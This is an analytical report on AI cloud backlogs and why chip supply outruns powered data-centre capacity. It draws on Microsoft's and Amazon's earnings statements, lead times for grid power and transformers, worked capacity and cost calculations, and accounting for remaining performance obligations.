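# AI cloud backlogs and the gap between chip supply and usable data centre capacity

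## From signed contract to running accelerator

An AI cloud backlog is the value of computing services that customers have signed contracts for but a cloud company has not yet delivered. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief of Google's parent company, put its cloud backlog at $462 billion at the end of March 2026. Amazon had roughly $496 billion of similar obligations three months later, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026).

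To turn signed contracts into revenue, a company needs AI chips and finished buildings with enough electricity and cooling to run them. Chips and buildings become available on different schedules. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* reported that Microsoft's chief executive has spoken of chips in inventory that the company could not plug in.

### What the customer rents

An accelerator is a chip designed for the repetitive arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google and Amazon design rivals called the TPU and Trainium. Accelerators work in large groups, mounted in cabinets called racks. A data centre is the building, or group of buildings, that houses the racks and supplies them with power, cooling and network links. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, describes Nvidia's standard rack in its explainer *What you need to know about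 AI data centers*. The rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

A cloud contract lets a customer use these machines without owning them. Small customers often rent on demand, with no commitment. Large AI customers tend to reserve capacity and commit to paying for it for years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July 2026 that these customers usually sign for at least five years, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*.

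The capacity often does not exist when the customer signs. In an April 2026 letter to Amazon shareholders, Jassy wrote that customer commitments already covered a substantial portion of that year's capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) at AWS, the company's cloud business. He added that much of the year's spending would earn revenue only in 2027 and 2028.

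### The steps and their lead times

A project begins with land, which companies choose mainly by whether enough electricity can reach it. Distance from users matters much less. According to Epoch AI's explainer, a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. Companies can therefore build where power is available, which in the United States often means Texas, the Midwest or the South. *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026) attributes the delays at some projects to access to electricity rather than land or chips.

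The grid connection is usually the longest step. The developer asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts. The utility studies whether its network can carry the load, plans upgrades, orders equipment, builds lines and a substation, and obtains regulators' approval. The industry calls the wait from the first request until the utility can deliver the power "time to power". The trade magazine Electrical Contractor gives a US average of four years, citing the 2026 outlook of the property firm JLL. In 2022 the wait was 12 to 18 months. Mercer gives five to 15 years for the grid infrastructure behind a data centre. That range seems too long to fit a four-year average unless it refers to major new transmission lines or power plants, so JLL's number is probably the better guide to an ordinary connection.

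Transformers account for part of the wait. They convert the very high voltage of long-distance lines into one that a building can use. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in which large units took an average of 128 weeks from order to delivery, and the very largest, which connect power plants to the grid, took 144. *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026), an opinion piece by an industry executive, cites PwC analysts for waits of up to four years, which is compatible with an average of two and a half. Demand for substation transformers rose 116 percent between 2019 and 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie data cited by Dunlop, and factories have not kept up.

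The developer can build while the utility does its work. The shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets, according to Electrical Contractor. Epoch AI estimates about two years for Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's large site in Texas, where some 3,000 people were working in July 2025. Some projects go much faster, such as xAI's first Colossus cluster, which was reportedly built in 122 days. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists shortages of skilled labour and equipment, along with local opposition, as threats to even high-profile projects.

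Cooling has to be ready before the racks can run. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove 100 kilowatts of heat from a single rack, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water. Chillers outside the building then release the heat into the air. This equipment is large enough to be visible in satellite images, and Epoch AI uses it to judge when a site has opened. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation for interior work, installing racks and connecting the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, it moves its estimated opening date later.

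Jassy said on a podcast in October 2026 that Amazon has to invest in data centres about two years before servers can be installed and generate revenue. Amazon can order the servers and networking equipment much later, often a few months before installation.

Testing and first use follow installation, but the dates companies announce for this stage are hard to compare. Some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, others when the computing clusters come online. Big sites also open in stages. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would start its first phase in March 2026 and reach full operation 18 months later, in September 2027.

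The customer pays only once the machines are working. According to Jassy's letter, Amazon spends its own money 6 to 24 months before it sends the first bill, depending on the component. Jassy added in the *Amazon Q1 FY26 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company would install much of what AWS was buying in 2026 in future years. Servers and networking equipment then take a little under three years to break even, Jassy said in July.

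Epoch AI's construction times are shorter than a four-year wait for power. The sites in its 2025 study took, or were expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, describes the largest sites as going from empty land to operation in under two years. But Epoch AI begins counting when land clearing or construction becomes visible, and by then a developer may have spent years in the utility's queue. Some of the biggest sites also generate their own electricity at first. The plan for Abilene was to start with gas generation at the site and connect to the grid later.

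### Why the steps fall out of line

Suppose a cloud company signs a contract in January 2027 for a site where it has not started any work, and begins every step on the same day. With the lead times above, the parts would be ready as follows.

| Input | Lead time | Earliest ready |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | A few months | Mid-2027 |
| Building and fit-out | 18–24 months, then 150 days | December 2028 to June 2029 |
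| Large transformer | 128 weeks | June 2029 |
| Grid power | Four years | January 2031 |

Cloud companies start the slow steps early and leave the quick ones until late, because accelerators ordered at the same time as electricity would arrive about three and a half years before it. A customer therefore usually signs after the company has committed to land and power but before it has bought the servers.

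According to Global Data Center Hub, developers now buy equipment such as transformers and turbines years before they find a customer or approve the project. Chevron, for example, ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it agreed to sell Microsoft the electricity they would generate for twenty years.

A company therefore has to guess how much capacity it will need, deciding on buildings two years ahead and on grid connections perhaps four years ahead, in a market where demand can change within months. If it guesses too high, it can hold off on buying servers. *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元*, a Chinese-language account by 叶 of Jassy's podcast interview, reports that Amazon would do this if it turned out not to need to fill the buildings. A company that guesses too low can buy more chips in a few months but will still have nowhere to put them.

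Ordering servers late reduces the risk of idle chips but doesn't eliminate it. If a company orders servers four months before a building opens, and two months later the utility delays power by a year, the chips will already be on their way.

"A few months" is probably the wait for a buyer that has already secured its supply, so it doesn't mean that chips are plentiful. In his April letter, Jassy wrote that customers had reserved a significant part of Trainium4, Amazon's next chip, about 18 months before its broad release. In October he described having to choose how to divide scarce memory between AI accelerators and ordinary servers.

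### The scarcest input

Deployable capacity is the computing that can run once chips, building, cooling, network and electricity are all in place. Because an accelerator needs every one of these at once, the scarcest sets the total:

*running accelerators = the smallest of: accelerators delivered; accelerators the electricity can supply; accelerators the cooling can serve; accelerators the network can connect*

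A data centre's usable capacity is limited by its scarcest input, so adding more of the others doesn't help until the supply of that input grows. Similarly, a site can open only when the last of its inputs is ready.

To apply the rule, one has to convert megawatts into accelerators:

*accelerators = site power ÷ (overhead factor × power per accelerator)*

The overhead factor, which engineers call power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the ratio of all the power a site draws to the power that reaches its computing equipment. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses make up the difference. The Uptime Institute (2025), a data centre research and advisory body, assumes an average of 1.3 for AI facilities, which are mostly new, against a worldwide average of around 1.6. Epoch AI uses 1.4 for AI sites at peak operation. The peak value is the right one for calculating how many chips a connection can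 support, because the supply has to be enough even in the worst hour of the year.

A 100-megawatt site that needs 1.4 watts of total power for each watt used by computing equipment can supply that equipment with about 71 megawatts. At 100 kilowatts a rack, that is enough for 714 racks. With 72 GPUs in each rack, the site can run about 51,000 accelerators, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts of rack power each.

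This figure is a ceiling, because the racks draw over 100 kilowatts and the switches that link them need power too. At 130 kilowatts a rack, the same site would run about 40,000 accelerators. Epoch AI elsewhere multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and everything else. By that method, 100 megawatts also supports 40,000 chips rated at one kilowatt each. A range of 40,000 to 50,000 seems reasonable for current hardware. The number also depends on the building's overhead factor. With racks at 100 kilowatts, an old building with a factor of 1.6 would run 45,000 accelerators, and a new one at 1.3 would run 55,000 on the same connection.

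Suppose the owner of this site has received 60,000 accelerators, but the contractor has finished only enough cooling for 80 megawatts of site power. The grid connection can power 51,000 accelerators and the finished cooling can support 41,000, so 41,000 run and 19,000 sit in a warehouse. Another 10,000 chips would also go into storage. Finishing the cooling would bring 10,000 more accelerators into use, and the grid connection would then be the limit.

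Idle chips are much more expensive than idle buildings. Epoch AI estimates typical capital costs per gigawatt of server power at $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. For the 71 megawatts in the example, that is about $2.1 billion for hardware and $1 billion for buildings, electrical equipment and land. Jassy's letter gives useful lives of five to six years for chips and servers and more than 30 for data centres. If the costs are spread evenly over those lives, a year of idleness wastes about $360 million to $430 million of hardware but only about $33 million of building. The comparison is rough, since much of the cooling and electrical equipment will wear out well before 30 years, but it explains why a company would much rather have a data centre ready before its servers arrive than after.

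Both kinds of waiting also delay revenue. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models a 100-megawatt US data centre and estimates that opening a year late would cost it more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its total value. In that model, time to power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives.

### What a backlog includes and leaves out

Backlog figures are based on remaining performance obligations (RPO), an accounting measure that companies report in their filings. RPO is the part of the price in signed contracts that the company has not yet earned by delivering the service. If a customer signs a five-year contract for $500 million and has received one year of service worth $100 million, the contract's RPO is $400 million.

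The backlog total combines money due next month with money due in 2032. Amazon's long-term contracts had a weighted average of 6.4 years left to run in mid-2026. EconoTimes notes that Amazon's figure does not show how much capacity is due each year, and that when the revenue arrives depends on how fast customers use the service and Amazon delivers it. Ashkenazi gave Alphabet's investors a timetable for just over half of the $462 billion backlog.

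Contract length therefore strongly affects the total. A five-year renewal adds five times as much as a one-year renewal for the same machines at the same annual price. US accounting rules also let companies leave out contracts with an original term of a year or less, and Amazon's $496 billion covers only longer contracts.

Outsiders can see the total backlog but not the cancellation terms, and Amazon's total has no breakdown by customer. Under the same rules, RPO generally excludes money that a customer could avoid paying by leaving without a substantial penalty. It includes the rest at face value, whether the customer is a government or a young company that would need to raise money to pay. Companies can also include different kinds of sales in their backlogs. Alphabet's nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 partly because it began to include sales of TPU hardware, a different business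 from renting out computers.

RPO also excludes demand that customers have not contracted for. Two large customers asked to buy all of Amazon's 2026 capacity in Graviton, its general-purpose processor, according to Jassy's letter. Amazon refused for the sake of its other customers, so the requests added nothing to RPO. Customers can also use more than they committed to. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that Google Cloud's customers had outpaced their initial commitments by 45 percent, and none of that extra use was in the backlog beforehand.

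A provider's backlog can be a poor guide to whether it is short of capacity, as an invented example shows. Provider A opens a new hall of 5,000 accelerators on schedule every January, and on the same day signs a five-year contract for the whole hall at $100 million a year. Provider B has 10,000 accelerators, all contracted for a total of $200 million a year, and $1 billion of signed work still to deliver. New customers ask B for another 5,000 accelerators every year, but it has no powered building to put them in, so it signs no new contracts.

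| Year | A signs | A delivers | A's backlog at year end | B delivers | B's backlog at year end | Accelerators B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500m | $100m | $400m | $200m | $800m | 5,000 |
| 2 | $500m | $200m | $700m | $200m | $600m | 5,000 |
| 3 | $500m | $300m | $900m | $200m | $400m | 5,000 |
| 4 | $500m | $400m | $1,000m | $200m | $200m | 5,000 |

A's backlog rises by 150 percent in three years although no customer waits even a day, while B's shrinks every year during a severe shortage.

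Delays increase a backlog, but an investor cannot tell by how much from the total alone. If A's second hall opened a year late, A would deliver only $100 million in year 2, and its backlog would rise from $400 million to $800 million by the end of that year. Ordinary growth would account for $300 million of the increase and the delay for $100 million. To separate the two, the investor would need to know when the hall was due to open and when it did.

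## Microsoft: accelerators without powered buildings

On an episode of the BG2 podcast dated 31 October 2025, Satya Nadella, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Brad Gerstner discussed whether the AI industry might build more computing capacity than it could use. Nadella said Microsoft's problem was instead getting electricity, and finishing buildings near a power supply, fast enough. He said Microsoft could buy chips, but some were sitting in inventory because it had no "warm shells" to plug them into, meaning finished data centres with power and cooling connected.

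Two days earlier, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had told investors on the company's October 2025 earnings call that demand for its cloud service, Azure, was well ahead of capacity. OpenAI had just committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

### How many chips were idle

Nadella did not say how many chips were idle, for how long, or which sites were late. Microsoft does not appear to have published a figure or corrected the remark since. Some of the chips may have been in the normal installation queue that all new servers go through.

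In the quarter before the podcast, Microsoft's capital expenditure was $34.9 billion. About half of that, or roughly $5.8 billion a month, went on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs (the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers). If each delivery waited one month before use, about $5.8 billion of hardware would have been idle at any time, and a three-month wait would have meant about $17 billion. These figures include hardware other than accelerators. Nadella's remark could describe a few weeks of ordinary handling or a serious mismatch between chips and buildings.

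The nearest thing to a later figure is Nadella's statement on Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call that the company had cut "dock-to-live" times for new GPUs in its largest regions by nearly 50 percent over the previous year. This is the time from a chip's arrival at the data centre to its first use, so it may leave out chips held in a warehouse elsewhere. He did not give the actual times.

Faster installation becomes more valuable as Microsoft buys more hardware. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026), about three-quarters of Microsoft's capital spending in the quarter to September 2026 went on short-lived assets. At that rate, a one-month delay in installation would leave about $11 billion of hardware idle, nearly twice as much as the same delay would have a year earlier.

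### The construction pause

Early in 2025, investors had worried that Microsoft was building too much. In *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*, Vlastelica and Purnell (2025) reported an analyst's finding that the company had dropped data centre leases, and later reports put the total at two gigawatts. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed this, finding that the two gigawatts consisted only of non-binding letters of intent, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers, Oracle and CoreWeave reap benefits*.

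SemiAnalysis thought Microsoft's decision to cut back its data centre expansion mattered more. At its peak, Microsoft had signed over 60 percent of new leases among the largest cloud companies, but it stopped leasing in mid-2024. It then froze 1.5 gigawatts of its own data centres planned for 2025 and 2026. At 40,000 to 50,000 accelerators per 100 megawatts, those sites could have held 600,000 to 750,000 if used entirely for AI.

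One likely reason is that Microsoft expected less work from OpenAI. In January 2025 it gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and kept a right of first refusal, according to Vlastelica and Purnell. It also reportedly passed up an option on nearly $12 billion of capacity at CoreWeave, a neocloud (a newer cloud company that mainly rents out accelerators). OpenAI took the option instead, according to TechRadar's *The AI economy is currently a closed loop*, and CoreWeave denied that any customer had cancelled a contract. Nadella gave Dwarkesh another reason in the interview *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, saying he had not wanted to build too much for one generation of chips when the next would need different power and cooling.

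Both reasons made sense at the time, but construction is so slow that Microsoft could not quickly make up the lost time when OpenAI made its $250 billion commitment in October 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* describes 2025 as the year OpenAI spread its business among Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google and others. The pause probably explains only part of the shortage of powered shells, since Amazon has also sold out of large blocks of capacity.

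Smaller customers noticed the shortage too. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was restricting new Azure subscriptions in some US regions, including Northern Virginia and Texas, and expected the limits to last into 2026.

### A shortage with a moving end date

Hood has given investors several dates for the shortage. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so the table converts her "first half" and "end of the fiscal year" into calendar dates.

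| Earnings call | What Hood expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI supply roughly in line with demand by June 2025 | Still short in June |
| April 2025 | Some AI shortage beyond June 2025 | Still short |
| July 2025 | Short through at least December 2025 | Still short in December |
| October 2025 | Short through at least June 2026 | Still short in June |
| April 2026 | Short through at least December 2026 | Still short in October |
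| July 2026 | No date | Still short in October |

Only the January 2025 statement predicted an end, and it was wrong. The later dates are minimums, so none has proved false. But in the 15 months from January 2025 to April 2026, the earliest possible end moved 18 months later.

In July 2026 Nadella said Microsoft had opened 88 data centres in the past year and added a gigawatt of capacity in the latest quarter. He expected total capacity to roughly double in two years. The shortage lasted because demand grew at least as fast as supply.

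Microsoft's RPO, the signed work it has yet to deliver, rose from $392 billion in September 2025 to $625 billion in December, when OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of the total. It reached $678 billion in June 2026. Hood expected Microsoft to turn roughly 30 percent of that, about $200 billion, into revenue within a year. The total also includes subscriptions to Office and other business software, many of which run for three years. These subscriptions help explain why Microsoft's contracts had an average of only 2.3 years left, against 6.4 for Amazon's long-term contracts. Including them also makes Microsoft's RPO a poor measure of unmet demand for AI computing.

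Azure's revenue is better evidence. On Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call, Hood forecast growth of 37 to 38 percent for the next quarter, before currency effects. Azure grew 39 percent, and on the April 2026 call she attributed the difference to capacity that had arrived earlier than planned. She then forecast 39 to 40 percent for the June quarter, and Azure grew 43 percent. This time she credited more efficient use of existing machines, earlier delivery of new ones and a change in the pricing of an AI coding product. Hood said customers bought the extra capacity in the same quarter it became available. If so, some of them had been waiting for it. Beating the forecasts proves little on its own, because companies often set forecasts they expect to beat.

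### Who gets the capacity

Microsoft uses its accelerators for its own products as well as for cloud customers. Its main AI products are Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Office, and GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code.

In January 2026 Hood explained how Microsoft divides new GPUs. It first covers the growing use of the two Copilots, then gives capacity to its own research and product development. Azure customers get the remainder. Microsoft also has to replace old servers. Hood suggested that investors read her Azure forecast as a statement of the capacity allocated to Azure. Azure grew 39 percent, and she said it would have grown more than 40 percent if she had given it all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

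Azure's growth rate is therefore partly a management decision, and it understates demand during a shortage. On the same call, Nadella defended the policy by arguing that a new Copilot customer is also valuable over the long run, and said he did not want to maximise one business at the expense of the others.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, relays a Business Insider report in which executives said Copilot was still getting computing capacity before Azure customers by the summer, even as Microsoft raised its cloud sales quotas by 30 percent.

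Microsoft's own businesses also ran short of computing capacity. Hale (2026) reports in *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity* that in June 2026 the company turned to Amazon's cloud for more computing power for GitHub, its code-hosting service. GitHub was moving to Azure at the time. Microsoft probably would not have paid its largest cloud rival if it had suitable machines to spare.

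More efficient software can ease the shortage without new construction. Nadella said in July that Microsoft had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot workloads since the start of the year. If use had stayed the same, that would have freed three-quarters of the machines running them, but use was growing quickly.

### Renting from neoclouds

A neocloud can supply the building, electricity and chips together, which makes it useful to a company that has chips but no powered building to put them in. Microsoft had committed more than $60 billion to neoclouds by early November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025). Introl's *Microsoft's $60B Neocloud Bet* puts the total at about $33 billion a month earlier.

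The largest deal, worth about $23 billion, was with the British company Nscale for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in the UK, Norway, Portugal and Texas. Another was with Nebius, for more than 100,000 GB300s. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft inks $33 billion in deals with 'neoclouds' like Nebius, CoreWeave* explains that Microsoft planned to use those chips for its internal teams and rent out its own data centres to customers. A third deal, with the Australian company IREN, was worth $9.7 billion over five years. CryptoRank's *Microsoft's neocloud commitments surpass $60B* reports that Microsoft agreed to pay 20 percent in advance.

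However, neoclouds have to go through the same steps as Microsoft, and several were late in 2026. Hood reported delays in October but did not name the suppliers. *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian-language summary of a Business Insider investigation, points to IREN and Nebius, based on an analysis by the research firm Aterio.

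IREN is building four data centres for Microsoft in Texas. A satellite image taken on 21 October showed that the fourth still lacked backup generators and cooling equipment. An equipment shortage had already delayed the first, which Microsoft accepted in August. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne is building a second site for Nebius to serve Microsoft. DataOne struggled to get permits for the generators it had chosen, then faced more delays when it tried to switch to fuel cells. Aterio estimates that about 140 megawatts of capacity there could be delayed until 2027.

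Microsoft may have caused some of the delay. EconoTimes cites a CNBC report that Microsoft asked for better networking equipment at IREN, which moved the expected start of service for some of the capacity to January or February 2027. IREN blamed supplier scheduling and a design change by a customer it did not name. A satellite image of an unfinished building cannot show whether the supplier fell behind or the customer changed the order.

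Microsoft cancelled a data centre project with Nscale in Britain in October, according to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026). Darren Hardman, who runs Microsoft in the UK and Ireland, told CNBC that the decision was related to Nscale's ability to get electricity, according to *Microsoft recorta neoclouds* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language article. The article adds that Microsoft chose not to renew a contract with Nscale in Texas.

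By November Microsoft was reviewing its neocloud suppliers more broadly, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg and CNBC. Microsoft had not yet decided which ones to stop using, CNBC reported. It had already let a contract for AI computing from Oracle lapse and was turning off the machines, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026).

A company short of capacity would not normally give any up. Bloomberg's sources said the Oracle machines used older Nvidia chips that no longer met Microsoft's specifications. Oracle replied that demand for older chips was strong and that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old GPUs at 20 percent above the original price. Both accounts can be true if other customers can use the older chips. The Oracle case is weak evidence against a shortage, but it suggests that Microsoft lacks particular kinds of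 capacity more than computing in general.

### Why late buildings lowered spending

Azure's revenue rose 48 percent to $33.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026. Microsoft disclosed the figure in dollars for the first time (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*). Capital expenditure was $45.2 billion, below the company's forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Hood said the spending figure reflected delays in deliveries of third-party capacity, and that demand still exceeded supply (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

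The lower spending partly reflects how accountants record leases, so it does not necessarily mean that Microsoft has become more cautious. If a lease covers most of an asset's useful life, US rules treat it as a finance lease, which is much like a purchase. Microsoft includes finance leases in its capital expenditure and records their full value in the quarter when the lease begins, which is generally when the landlord hands over the building.

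Suppose Microsoft has agreed to a finance lease worth $3 billion on a data centre due on 20 September, and the landlord finishes it on 10 October. The delay moves $3 billion of capital expenditure from the September quarter to the next one. Microsoft doesn't save any money, and its customers wait another 20 days.

A late building can also delay server purchases. Like Amazon, Microsoft buys its expensive chips late, as Hood told investors in July, so it can postpone an order if it learns of a delay early enough. Hood did not say how much of the October shortfall came from leases and how much from servers.

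Microsoft does not expect to make up the September quarter's shortfall of almost $5 billion by the end of 2026. It cut its spending forecast for the year by about the same amount, from about $175 billion to about $170 billion. It had spent $118 billion by the end of September, which leaves about $52 billion for the last three months. According to Blanco, Hood said some GPU contracts had moved into the first half of 2027.

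An earlier and larger reduction came from an accounting change, not from delays. In April Hood had forecast $190 billion for the year. In July she lowered this to $175 billion because Microsoft now assumes that its buildings will last 25 years instead of 15. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a building expected to last 15 years but only 60 percent of one expected to last 25. More of Microsoft's new leases will therefore count as operating leases, which are not part of capital expenditure. Hood said the company's investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

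### What an idle rack costs

Microsoft has not said what it pays for a rack of accelerators, but Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, a rack that draws 100 to 130 kilowatts would cost $3 million to $3.9 million. A $3.6 million rack depreciated evenly over a useful life of five years would lose $60,000 of its value each month it sat idle.

The lost rent is larger. Microsoft agreed to pay Nscale about $23 billion for 200,000 chips, or $115,000 per chip. If the contract runs for five years, as many neocloud contracts do, a rack of 72 chips earns about $138,000 a month. IREN is buying $5.8 billion of hardware to earn $9.7 billion over five years under its contract. At that ratio, a $3.6 million rack earns about $100,000 a month.

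An idle rack also saves its owner about $10,000 a month in electricity, at 130 kilowatts, an overhead factor of 1.3 and an assumed eight cents per kilowatt-hour. If the building does not exist yet, the owner also avoids its cost, perhaps another $6,000 a month over 25 years. The net loss at Nscale's price is then about $120,000 a month, before staff and other running costs.

| Measure of the cost | Per rack, per month |
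|---|---|
| Hardware price spread over five years | $60,000 |
| Lost rent at IREN's ratio | $100,000 |
| Lost rent at Nscale's price | $138,000 |
| Lost rent at Nscale's price, less avoided costs | About $120,000 |

These figures should not be added together, because the rent pays for the hardware. They also hold only if a lost month of rent is never recovered. Hood said in January that Microsoft's GPU contracts with some of its largest customers cover the chips' entire useful life. If such a contract starts six months late but still runs for its full term, Microsoft still receives all the rent, but later. The main cost is then the return lost on the money tied up, which at 8 percent a year is $24,000 a month for a $3.6 million rack, plus any value the chips lose as newer models appear.

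The cost of a delay depends on how useful the chips will be at the end of their lives. The delay mostly postpones income if four-year-old GPUs keep renting at a premium, as Oracle reports, but that income is lost permanently if customers abandon old chips, as Microsoft did at Oracle.

Even a large stock of idle racks would be hard for an outsider to detect. At Nscale's price, the lost rent on 1,000 idle racks, or 72,000 accelerators, would be about $414 million over three months, just over 1 percent of Azure's revenue in the September 2026 quarter.

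Uninstalled accelerators do not show up in depreciation either. Depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life, begins under US rules when the asset is ready for its intended use. A rack in a warehouse without power or cooling is not ready, so Microsoft counts it in capital expenditure when it arrives but does not yet charge any of its cost against profit.

Microsoft depreciates its servers over six years, so a $3.6 million rack reduces its reported profit by $50,000 a month once it is in service. If the rack arrives in July 2026 and the building gets power in January 2027, the charge runs from January 2027 to December 2032. Microsoft still values the rack at its full price on the day it enters service, although the chips are already six months old. It would have to record a loss before then only if it concluded that it could no longer recover what it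 had paid. Once the rack is in service, the monthly charge continues even if the rack sits idle.

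## Amazon: capacity sold two years ahead

Jassy described a different situation at Amazon than Nadella did at Microsoft. On Amazon's October 2026 earnings call, he said AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. He added that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). A week earlier, he had said on a podcast that AWS had sold its large blocks of capacity for 2026 and most of its capacity for 2027.

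### A year of backlog growth

Amazon reports the backlog at the end of each quarter on its earnings calls. The last column shows the backlog divided by AWS's annualised revenue, which is four times the quarter's revenue.

| Quarter ending | Backlog | AWS revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Backlog in years of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $200bn | $33.0bn | 20% | 1.5 |
| December 2025 | $244bn | $35.6bn | 24% | 1.7 |
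| March 2026 | $364bn | $37.6bn | 28% | 2.4 |
| June 2026 | $496bn | $42.2bn | 37% | 2.9 |
| September 2026 | $578bn | $46.0bn | 39% | 3.1 |

The backlog almost tripled in a year, while quarterly revenue rose by 39 percent. A few very large contracts explain much of the difference. Jassy said in MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that the March figure left out a new agreement with Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. The backlog rose by $132 billion in the June quarter. If Amazon added the whole agreement in that quarter, it made up at least three-quarters of the increase.

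Jassy told analysts in April that the backlog had "reasonable breadth" and did not come from just one or two customers. On the same call he said customers had committed to spend more than $225 billion on Trainium, including very large commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI. That was 62 percent of the March backlog. If the $225 billion already included the new Anthropic contract, it is fairer to compare it with a backlog of at least $464 billion, which makes the share about half.

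Amazon gives less detail about power. In the *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (October 2025), Jassy said that AWS had added more than 3.8 gigawatts in the previous 12 months, had twice as much power as in 2022, and was on track to double that again by 2027. He said this capacity consisted of power, data centres and chips, which suggests that the gigawatts describe working sites and not just electricity contracts. Amazon said it added 3.9 gigawatts in calendar year 2025.

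Amazon did not state its total power on these occasions, but the October figures imply a minimum. If capacity doubled between 2022 and September 2025, and 3.8 gigawatts of the increase came in the final 12 months, AWS must have had at least 3.8 gigawatts in 2022 and 7.6 gigawatts by September 2025. To double again by the end of 2027, it would have to add at least 7.6 gigawatts in 27 months, or about 3.4 gigawatts a year. Its 2025 pace of 3.8 gigawatts a year would be enough for that minimum, but Amazon would have to build faster if its total was much higher.

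When Amazon set its target of doubling its 2025 power by the end of 2027, its backlog was $200 billion. In July 2026 an analyst pointed out that the backlog had since grown to 2.5 times that size, and asked what this meant for capacity in 2028 and beyond. Jassy replied that Amazon's spending projections already accounted for the backlog, according to StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript with a Chinese translation. He said Amazon was still on track to meet the 2027 target, but gave no target for later years and no figure in gigawatts for 2026. Grid connections take so long that Amazon probably could not have raised the 2027 target much. Much of the newly signed work must therefore fall in 2028 or later.

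### How much is due in a year

The contracts in the $496 billion June backlog had a weighted average of 6.4 years left to run. If Amazon delivered the whole backlog evenly over 6.4 years, about $78 billion would fall due in the first year, less than half of AWS's annualised revenue of $169 billion at the time.

The real amount depends on the mix of contracts and how quickly each one starts. All three schedules below are consistent with a $496 billion backlog and an average of 6.4 years.

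| Assumption | Due in the first year |
|---|---|
| Every contract has 6.4 years left, with equal delivery each year | $78bn |
| Half the value has 2 years left and half has 10.8, with equal delivery each year | $147bn |
| Every contract has 6.4 years left, but the first year runs at half the later rate | $42bn |

Contracts for ordinary cloud services probably resemble the second schedule, since some are short and customers are already using the machines. A large AI contract is more likely to start slowly, because Amazon has to build much of the capacity first. For example, Amazon would need to earn an average of about $35 billion a year from its Trainium commitments to reach $225 billion over 6.4 years. In April, all of AWS's AI services together were bringing in a little over $15 billion a year.

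Even the part due in the first year includes work for customers whose machines are already running, so it does not measure unmet demand. Jassy wrote in April that capacity limits left AWS with "unserved demand", but he did not quantify it.

The backlog is also too small to account for the growth Amazon expects. Amazon (2026) projects that AWS revenue will grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. If AWS earns about $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026, its revenue for the year will be about $176 billion. At 40 percent annual growth, it would earn $246 billion in 2027 and $345 billion in 2028, or $591 billion in total. That is slightly more than the whole September backlog, and Amazon will deliver much of that backlog after 2028, so much of the $591 billion would have to come from renewals, new contracts and customers who pay as they go.

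### What "sold out" meant

Jassy made the remark on a podcast from the investment firm a16z, released on 23 October 2026. EconoTimes reported that he said 2027 was "largely sold out" and that "a good chunk" of 2028 had been sold too. He had told investors nearly the same thing in July.

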